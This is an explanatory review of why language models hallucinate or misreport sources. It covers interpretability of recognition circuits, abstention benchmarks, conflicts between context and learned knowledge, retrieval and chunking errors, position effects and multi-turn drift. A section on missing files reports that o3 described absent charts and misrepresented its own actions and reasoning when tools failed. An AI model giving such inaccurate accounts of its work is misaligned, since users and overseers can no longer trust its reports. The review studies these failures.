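Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident, but they did not look inside the models to check. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, followed the computations a model performs as it writes and examined the internal step between recognising a subject and answering a question about it.

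Anthropic researchers found that Claude declines to answer questions by default. Some of its internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can link to a concept, respond to familiar people and things. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers describe "a pool of features which inhibit this default circuit". When a familiar name activates these features, they switch off the default, and the model answers.

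Errors occur when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. Recognising the name has already overridden the model's default of declining, so it produces something plausible. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also describes this override as sometimes incorrect. The override would explain why a model can decline a question about an obscure person yet give a confident wrong answer about a famous one. For example, a model would be likely to invent a birthday for a scientist whose name is on dozens of papers but whose birthday is in none of them.

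The same thing might happen with documents. If a press release about a well-known company leaves out its profits, the company's name could switch off the default response and the model could supply a figure. This is a guess, since the finding concerns facts that a model recalls from training rather than documents it is given. The finding also comes from Claude models, and others may work differently.

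### Answers about files that never arrived

When an upload fails or a search tool returns an error, the assistant sometimes describes the missing document anyway. To measure this, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

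In a related test, OpenAI broke the web-browsing tools that a model needed to answer a question. The system card counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or reasoning, whether or not the model intended to deceive. By that measure, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI says models may learn during training to be overconfident about uncertain answers because this can earn a high reward. To counter it, the company gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, by disabling tools or removing important content from requests, and rewarded the model for reporting the problem. GPT-5's improvement over o3 supports Kalai and colleagues' view that rewards matter, although the two models also differed in other ways.

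The tests closely resemble that training, so they may overstate how well the model applies what it learned to other situations. On AbstentionBench, which uses a wider range of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, up from 44% for o3. Even if GPT-5 notices that an attachment is missing, it may not notice when an attachment it has received lacks the fact a user asks for.

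The problem also came back in a later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was at first more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts had strict rules such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. Developers often set such rules so that other software can read the output, but a format that accepts only a number needs some way to record that the source doesn't give one.

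### Knowing more and abstaining well

A more knowledgeable model has fewer occasions to guess, but it may still guess whenever it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures knowledge and the tendency to guess separately. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

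In Artificial Analysis' late 2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the most right answers, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the cases where it did not give the right answer. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%.

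Earlier results also show that the model with the most right answers can have a lower net score than another model. When GPT-5.5 led with 57% right answers, its net score was only 20, which implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33 at the time, although Gemini had fewer right answers.

A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model good, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A high rate also does not mean that most answers are wrong. Fable 5.2 had a high rate, but there were relatively few questions it did not answer correctly. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. If each wrong answer lost nine points, as it would at a threshold of 0.9, Fable 5.2 would score below zero and would have done better to decline every question. However, it was not answering under that rule, and might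 have abstained more if it had been.

These questions come without sources, so they test whether a model abstains when it hasn't learned the answer, not whether it can detect that a contract lacks a termination date or that a trial report omits the patients' ages. A model that does the first may not do the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in one of Joren and colleagues' benchmarks when it had no documents, but on their hand-labelled questions it answered wrongly 40% of the time when the text was insufficient.

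## Why do models change or add facts when the right passage is in front of them?

Suppose a shop gives customers 60 days to ask for a refund. A user attaches the shop's policy and asks an assistant how long they have, and it replies "30 days", even though the correct answer is in its context window. A 30-day refund period is common and probably appeared often in the model's training data. The policy raises the score for "60", but what the model learned in training raises the score for "30", and the software uses these scores to pick the next token.

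### Reading and recalling

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that list twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network adds what it computes from the current position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

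Researchers often describe attention as reading and the feed-forward networks as recalling. Attention consists of many units called heads, and some of these, called copying heads, can carry "60" from the policy to the place where the model is writing its answer. A feed-forward network works more like a lookup table. When the numbers it receives match a pattern, such as a sentence about refunds, it adds what usually followed that pattern in training, which might be "30 days". *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed the facts a model states by altering these networks. The division is a simplification, because each feed-forward network also works on whatever attention has just added.

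Learned knowledge is stronger for some facts than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that a model is less likely to follow a passage that conflicts with what it learned if the training text stated the learned fact often, and also if it stated it consistently. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute, which are often the facts for which a user needs a source.

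The resulting errors are hard to spot because they fit the sentence. A wrong number is usually a common one, like 30 days. A wrong name may be partly right. The "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" in the BBC example seems to join a surname from the article to the first name of Nigel Farage, the party's best-known leader. If a policy lists the dates of two revisions, the model may attach the wrong date to the 60-day rule.

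An assistant can also merge two documents into one claim. Suppose the shop allows 60 days to return clothes and, under a separate policy, accepts returned electronics only with a receipt. An assistant given both policies might write that customers can return electronics within 60 days if they have a receipt. Both details come from the sources, so the error need not involve anything the model learned in training.

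### Does the balance predict errors?

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the competition inside a model. They calculated two scores for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked statements that the source did not support. The context score compares the model's internal representation of each new token with those of the source tokens that an attention head attended to most. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the probabilities for the next token.

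Nearly all of the model's attention heads (1,006 of 1,024) had a higher average context score in faithful answers than in faulty ones. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in the faulty answers. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be copying heads. They had usually attended to the right text, but the model then lost the information while writing.

These are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Each change made the faithful answers less likely, and by more than the same change to other parts of the model. This is good evidence that the two mechanisms affect faithfulness, at least in Llama 2 7B.

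The researchers then combined the scores into an error detector and tested it on three Llama models. On RAGTruth, its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.82. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Much of that result may come from the mix of tasks in the data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, retested the detector on each task separately. These are their figures for Llama 2 7B.

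| Task | Answers with an error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Turning structured data into text | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 |

The detector scores higher on the whole set than on any of its parts. Errors are much more common in the data-to-text task, so a detector can score well by recognising the task without recognising the errors. Dubanowska and colleagues showed this with a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else, which scored 0.71. When they tested a version of the detector tuned on RAGTruth for Llama 3 8B on a second dataset, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

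It is also unclear what the two scores measure. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that ReDeEP showed that its scores correlate with errors, but did not verify that they reflect how much the model uses the source and its own knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the source and heads that favoured memory swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two. So a developer can't identify the "source heads" once and rely on them.

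Dassen and colleagues studied citations in long reports written by two small Llama models. They found that the feed-forward networks contributed more strongly when the citation was correct, which conflicts with the simple account. Their explanation is that learned knowledge can confirm what the source says. If the refund policy had said 30 days, the source and the learned knowledge would both have pushed towards the right answer. A strong contribution from learned knowledge is a warning only when that knowledge disagrees with the source, and measuring the strength of the contribution does not show whether it disagrees.

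### Missing, misaligned or overridden

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) changed what information a model could use and compared its answers. They used 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They split these into about 35,000 smaller questions, called facets. For example, "What nationality is the director of this film?" becomes one question about who directed the film and another about that person's nationality.

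A search system found five passages for each facet. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B then answered each facet in three ways: using only the passages, using the passages and their own knowledge, and using no passages. When the models could use only the passages, the prompt told them to reply "NO_ANSWER" if the passages did not clearly support an answer. The researchers sorted the facets by comparing the results.

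| Category | What it is meant to capture | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misaligned | The passages were on the topic but did not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | The model ignored relevant passages and used its own knowledge | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The model failed without the passages and succeeded with them | 38.1% | 37.6% |
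| Robust | The model was right in all three tests | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Models overrode the evidence four times as often as searches failed on the medical questions, and seven times as often on HotpotQA. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come more from how models use evidence than from a failure to find it.

The categories do not establish this. A facet counts as overridden if the search found apparently relevant passages and the model failed with the passages alone but succeeded when it could use its own knowledge. That would also happen if the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. The model would then be right to reply "NO_ANSWER" with the passages alone, and could answer correctly from memory in the other tests without having ignored the passages.

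The paper's example looks like such a case. One facet asks whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American college football award. The model gave no answer from the passages alone and correctly said yes in the other two tests. The researchers class the evidence as overridden but also describe it as insufficient to fully support the answer, which would make this a case of insufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition.

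The share of medical facets counted as search failures was 0.1% for Llama, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 20.6% for Gemini, even though all three received passages from the same search system. This is another reason to doubt the count, because a measure of search quality should not vary that much with the model that reads the results. To compare failures to find evidence with failures to use it, someone would first have to check whether each set of passages contained the answer.

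Retrieval clearly helped, correcting the model on about 38% of facets in both datasets. Models also tended to do better on whole questions when they could combine the passages with their own knowledge. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Gemini's answers scored 0.47 for overlap with the reference answer when it used only the passages, 0.52 with no passages and 0.58 with both. But letting models use their own knowledge alongside the passages made about 30% of answers worse. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly called an Ottoman grand vizier a Serb when it had no passages, but answered "Bosnian" when it had them.

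### Giving the source more weight

Developers can shift the balance towards the source when the software chooses each token. Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, runs the model twice, once with the source and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. For each token it calculates

> adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the source − a × score without it

where a sets the strength of the adjustment. In the refund example, suppose that "60" scores 2.0 with the policy and 0.5 without it, while "30" scores 2.2 with the policy and 2.5 without it. In ordinary decoding "30" has the higher score, 2.2 to 2.0, even though the model has the policy. With a at 0.5, the adjusted scores are:

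> "60": 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75
>
> "30": 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05

Now "60" has the higher score. The policy had raised the score of "60" by 1.5 and lowered the score of "30" by 0.3, and the formula adds half of each change again. Any value of a above about 0.11 would reverse the order. The software can still answer "30" if it samples. If these were the only two options, the adjustment would reduce the share of "30" answers at temperature 1 from 55% to 33%.

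Context-Fidelity Boosting, the 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, instead adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source. The simplest version uses a fixed bonus. A second increases it when the source changes the model's predictions more, and a third gives more of it to tokens that the model is attending to or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source. In the refund example, the fixed bonus would raise the score of "60" relative to "30", unless the policy also said the shop pays refunds within 30 days, because then both numbers would receive it.

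The table compares the second version with context-aware decoding and with AdaCAD, a variant that sets the strength of the adjustment automatically. All results are for Llama 2 13B. The first row gives an automatic score for factual consistency, and the other two give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Context-Fidelity Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 26.9 | 38.8 | 55.0 |
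| Questions where the source agrees with learned knowledge (NQ-Synth) | 47.9 | 39.7 | 56.0 |
| Questions where the source contradicts it (NQ-Swap) | 44.9 | 74.2 | 26.0 |

The new method does best on the summaries and where the source and the model agree, and worst where they directly conflict, as in the refund example. Zhang and colleagues compare it with other methods that adjust the scores, not with ordinary decoding, so their results show how the methods rank but not how many errors each prevents. They also tested only small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

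Tying a model more closely to its source also makes it repeat the source's errors. NQ-Swap replaces the correct answer in each passage with a different one, and a model gets credit for repeating the replacement. AdaCAD's 74% therefore means that the model gave the planted answer about three times in four. If the shop had cut its refund period to 30 days but left the old policy online, context-aware decoding would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, using the same scores as before. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect with prompts. Models abandoned about twice as many correct answers when told to follow an outdated document.

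No single setting is right for every request. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* points out that the same conflict between a passage and what the model learned in training can call for opposite answers, depending on what the user asked for.

### Does longer reasoning make answers less faithful?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to go back to the source but also fills the context window with their own text, including any mistakes.

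Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, tested whether small open models could still copy from a source after reasoning. They gave each model a long table that matched keys to values, for example the number 2880 to a random string of ten characters. Sometimes the prompt named the key, and sometimes the model had to solve a maths problem to find it. In a third test, the researchers used cases where the model had solved the problem correctly. They interrupted it as it began to look up the value and supplied the start of the right row, so it only had to copy the rest. The results table shows how often the model gave the correct value, for sources of up to about 32,000 tokens.

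| Model | Key given | Key found by solving a problem | Start of the row supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

In one case, Qwen3 correctly worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 keys from the table and then gave a value that was not in the table, though it had ten characters like the real ones. When the researchers supplied the start of the row, the model produced the same wrong string. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text the model writes while reasoning distracts it when it tries to copy.

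The two Qwen3 rows complicate this, because turning on thinking mode made the model worse at looking up a key it had been given but better when it had to work out the key first. Even with thinking off, a model writes out some steps to solve a maths problem, so the study does not simply compare reasoning with no reasoning.

The researchers reduced the problem by training models to mark when they were about to quote. The software then allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the context window. On the maths version of the task with shorter sources, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 23.0% to 97.6%. The method guarantees an exact copy, but the model can still choose an irrelevant passage. It may also quote its own earlier text, so it can repeat its own mistakes.

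A model's reasoning can also be unfaithful to a passage when its final answer is faithful. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, asked small reasoning models questions about supplied passages and used a larger model to judge every sentence of their reasoning. On one set of questions about news articles, 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were faithful throughout. For Qwen3 1.7B, the figures were 92% and 28%.

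This measure is strict, since a long chain fails if even one sentence is unsupported. When the researchers counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, the share of faithful chains rose to 39% for the DeepSeek model and 53% for Qwen3. The false steps could still lead to unfaithful answers. Nie and colleagues wrote new questions based on those steps and chose the ones that caused the most errors, and the models answered these unfaithfully about half the time or more. Larger models gave more faithful answers, and a 7-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model reached 87% on the same news questions. These figures compare a model's reasoning with its answers, so they do not show whether the answers would have been better without the reasoning.

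In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on and off. They described simple game worlds and asked the models what was there or what would happen next. Thinking reduced errors about things stated in the description from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus and from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet. But errors about cause and effect, such as where a fire would spread, rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus and from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet. More reasoning may therefore affect how well a model reads a passage and how well it draws conclusions from it in different ways, though these tests used games instead of ordinary documents.

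The way a model reasons seems to affect how faithful its summaries are. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight ways of prompting a model to reason, and three models trained to reason, on eight datasets. The prompts often brought summaries closer to the reference versions but could make them less faithful to the source. The reasoning models tended to produce summaries that were more faithful but less like the reference versions. Having those models reason for longer did not reliably help, and sometimes reduced factual consistency.

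Evidence is also divided on whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more when they answer general-knowledge questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but such comparisons often involve models that also differ in other ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) switched thinking on and off within the same models, and for most of them thinking reduced hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, partly because with thinking off it declined to answer more than 58% of the questions.

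A broader review in October 2026 found no firm evidence of a general trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a specific change that improved a model's reasoning but made it less factually reliable under matched conditions. None of the comparisons established such a case.

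## How does context get lost between the source and the answer?

A model can misreport a source because it overrides a passage it received or because the passage never reached its context window. A company's files are usually too large to fit, so the assistant selects a few passages for each question, and these can leave out a condition stated elsewhere. The model can also miss details in long inputs and conversations, even when the full text is in the window.

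### How search separates a rule from its exception

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into pieces called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its subject. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and looks for the chunks with the most similar numbers. Some systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to compare each of the best candidates with the question and rank them. The language model receives only the top few chunks.

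A common measure of similarity between a question q and a chunk c is

> similarity = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + …) / (length of q × length of c)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions.

In the example of the shop that gives customers 60 days to ask for a refund, suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about returns, and the second how much it is about discounted goods. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which don't have such neat meanings.) A customer's question, "How long do I have to return a jacket?", becomes 0.9 and 0.1.

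| Chunk | Numbers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers can return any item for a full refund within 60 days." | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.991 |
| "This does not apply to clearance stock. Those sales are final." | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.323 |
| "Customers who return an item by post get the refund on their original card." | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.994 |

The formula compares subjects, so the chunk about postal returns gets the highest score even though it doesn't answer the question. If the system passes on two chunks, the model receives the first and the third and answers "60 days", but a customer who bought the jacket on clearance has no right to a refund. The answer is faithful to everything the model received, so anyone who checks it against those passages will find nothing wrong.

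*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such failures from a working system. In one, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The best passage explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form. The passage didn't name the Philippines, so the search scored it low, and the answer listed geography, climate and topography as the causes.

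Developers can cut documents at paragraph and section breaks or let neighbouring chunks overlap. They can also make the chunks larger, which keeps more exceptions in the same chunk as their rules. But a large chunk covers several subjects, so it matches a question about any one of them less well.

### Old versions and conflicting sources

Suppose the shop used to allow 30 days and left the old policy online. The two versions differ by one number, so they get almost the same similarity score, and the formula doesn't include dates. If the date appears only at the top of the document, chunking may have separated it from the rule. A developer can store a date with every chunk and filter out old ones, as long as someone has recorded which documents no longer apply.

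Two current sources can also disagree, for example if the shop's website and its receipts give different periods. An assistant that retrieves only one of them will give a clear answer, and the user won't learn about the conflict.

If both versions reach the model, it still has to detect the difference. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 questions with 20 documents each and found 65 that it answered better with thinking turned on. Without thinking, it had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in 38% of those cases and had missed the most relevant document in another 28%. The count leaves out conflicts that defeated the model both with and without thinking.

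### Which stage fails most often?

Leung and colleagues tested a system modelled on those that companies use with 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. A language model judged 832 of the answers (27%) wrong. They then used an automatic classifier to assign each error to a stage and one of 16 types. Finally, they changed the system to cut documents between sentences and pass more chunks to the model, and repeated the test.

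| Stage | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small | 0 | 0 |
| | Chunks too large | 32 | 10 |
| | Chunk separated from its context | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Relevant chunk not found | 229 | 122 |
| | Chunks only loosely related | 33 | 8 |
| | Keywords match but meaning doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Relevant chunk ranked too low | 53 | 28 |
| | Irrelevant chunk ranked too high | 6 | 0 |
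| Generation | Model should have abstained | 6 | 5 |
| | Invented content | 34 | 53 |
| | Reliance on learned knowledge | 4 | 0 |
| | Incomplete answer | 17 | 26 |
| | Chunks misinterpreted | 178 | 164 |
| | Question not addressed | 14 | 8 |
| | Events in the wrong order | 3 | 13 |
| | Wrong number or calculation | 16 | 19 |
| All stages | | 832 | 534 |

About two-thirds of the original errors arose before the model began to write. The changes cut errors in chunking, retrieval and reranking by more than half, while errors in generation rose from 272 to 288. In a second test, on Wikipedia passages that people had divided into self-contained pieces, the classifier found no chunking errors.

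The counts for each type are rough. The researchers examined 377 of the errors by hand, and the classifier's labels matched theirs for the stage in only 58% of cases and for the type in 40%. By the human count, 75% of the errors arose before generation, a higher share than by the classifier's count.

Invented content makes up only 4% of the original errors, and Leung and colleagues suggest that other problems may deserve more attention. But the classification is based on the earliest cause of each error. If the search misses a chunk and the model fills the gap with an invented fact, the error counts as a retrieval failure. The 4% therefore doesn't measure what share of wrong answers contain invented content.

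Search can do much worse when users and documents use different words. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, took 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the South Korean finance ministry and searched 41,389 passages of law for the provisions that officials had cited in reply. For 52% to 56% of the questions, depending on the search method, the top 200 results included none of those provisions. People had described their situations in everyday language, while the law used technical terms. Combining semantic search with keyword search barely helped, raising the share of questions with at least one cited provision in the top 200 from 47.6% to 48.1%.

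GPT-4o then answered each question from the reranker's top 20 passages. Its conclusion and reasoning matched the official's in about 13% of cases, compared with 10% when it had no documents. GPT-4o also labelled the causes of its wrong answers, attributing about 72% to misinterpreting the law and 27% to retrieval.

Those labels are hard to reconcile with a search that found no cited provision for more than half of the questions. GPT-4o assigned the labels after seeing the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so it could not check whether those passages included the right law. In one set-up, GPT-4o and a Korean model, EXAONE, wrote their answers from identical passages, yet GPT-4o attributed 27% of its own errors and 60% of EXAONE's to retrieval.

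Kim and Lee also conclude that retrieving more of the relevant law can make answers worse, but that link was statistically significant in only two of their 12 set-ups and was reversed in four. The models always received 20 passages, so the study did not test the effect of giving them more text. The evidence on ranking is stronger, since in all six set-ups with GPT-4o, wrong answers were less common when the reranker had put the relevant provisions nearer the top.

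### Does the position of a passage matter?

A developer can avoid some of these failures by giving the model the whole document, since some models now accept a million tokens. But the model may not use every part of it equally well. In 2023 the paper *Lost in the Middle* reported that models answered best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the input, and that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle.

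Another test from that year hid one sentence in a long text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) recounts that Claude 2.1 found the sentence only 27% of the time. Developers then worked on this weakness, and OpenAI later reported that GPT-4.1 found the sentence every time, wherever it was in a million tokens.

Li and colleagues repeated the *Lost in the Middle* experiment with newer models, using 500 questions in each language. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer appeared in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Thinking made the results more even. The researchers picked the other 19 documents at random, whereas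 a real search returns passages on similar subjects, which are easier to confuse.

Position can matter much more when the surrounding text resembles the passage the model needs. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of solved maths problems, MiMo-v2-Flash correctly answered 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 100% at the end and 68% in the middle, while three other recent models' scores differed by four points or less between the two positions.

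When the target problem was surrounded by other unsolved problems, all four newer models did worse with the target in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to targets in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A contract with many similar clauses might cause the same confusion, but the study tested only maths and science questions, and used only 50 per condition.

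The effect of a passage's position in the input also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026) found that accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but highest there for most models when they had to restore a missing sentence. Developers who need to shorten an input should not just cut out the middle, because text that is hard for a model to use may still contain the answer (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026).

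### Finding one fact and combining many

Current models do well at finding a single sentence. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the basic needle test of this skill as largely saturated, but says performance drops sharply when the relevant information is plentiful and scattered. For example, a model needs only one fact to answer "What notice period does this contract set?", but to answer "Which of these 40 contracts let the customer leave early?" it needs a fact from every contract, and the answer is wrong if it misses one.

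In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 on locating information but only 57.7 on combining information from across a text. *Oolong* (2025) shows that combining information gets harder as texts get longer. The scores below are some of its results on artificial texts in which the model had to collect and analyse many separate items.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
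|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |

These models date from 2025, but a newer result shows a similar pattern at greater lengths. On GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a long list, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. The figures come from the website Agentpedia, which attributes them to Anthropic's system card.

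Extra text can worsen a model's answers even when the model easily finds the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted distracting text between the evidence and the question. All five models did worse, although they could reproduce the evidence word for word.

### Conditions that arrive one message at a time

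People often give an assistant details over several messages. To test the effect of this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a second model play the user, revealing at most one piece per message. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

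All 15 models did worse when a task was reworded into pieces and spread over several messages, by an average of 39%. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best attempts became only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the details, make assumptions about the rest and then build on those answers. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation.

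One of the six tasks was to summarise about 20 documents with citations. GPT-4.1's score, which combines coverage with correct attribution, fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100 when the request came in pieces. o3's score fell less, from 30.7 to 26.5.

Reminding the model of the details helped only partly. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in the split conversations, 76.6 when a final message repeated everything the user had said, and 90.9 when one message gave all the details. A user who has added several conditions during a conversation may therefore do better to start a new one with all of them in the first message than to send a reminder.

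The conversations were simulated, and the models date from early 2025 or before. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still have the problem, and that training small models let them recover 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants.

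### False references that come back

An assistant's own answers stay in the context window alongside the source, so later answers can build on an early mistake. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 950 hard questions about law, medicine, research and programming. A second model wrote two follow-up questions for each, and the model under test had to cite its sources. A judge model then looked up the cited works and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or did not support the claim. For programming, it looked for software packages and functions that don't exist.

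Nothing in the context window marks which references the model invented. In the research questions, models repeated between 3.7% and 20.5% of the false references from their first answers later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

Hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on earlier mistakes, but the repeated references are only a small part of the total, and the follow-up questions may have been harder than the first ones. Rates fell in programming, perhaps because the conversations narrowed to specific pieces of code.

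Web search reduced the average hallucination rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. Most of the remaining errors in the research questions involved real publications. With search, 7.0% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5% were not supported by the cited source. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. For example, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although, according to the paper, their answers must not change over time.

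Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions about specialised knowledge, so these rates do not describe everyday use. For about 120 claims, their judge agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

### What an assistant's memory leaves out

When a long conversation fills the context window, some assistants replace the earlier messages with a summary. Some also keep notes for future conversations. Suppose a user attaches the paragraph about velarin and discusses it at length. The assistant later reduces the discussion to "User is researching velarin for migraine. In a trial, patients had two fewer headache days a month than on placebo."

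This leaves out that the drug helped only patients taking no other preventive medicine. If the user then says they already take one and asks whether velarin might help, the assistant no longer has the sentence that answers the question.

Each summary is based on the previous one, so a condition dropped from one will not return unless the user repeats it or the assistant reopens the document. If a condition had a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarising, it would survive ten rounds only about 35% of the time. Repeated summarising could also preserve a false reference while dropping the doubts about it.

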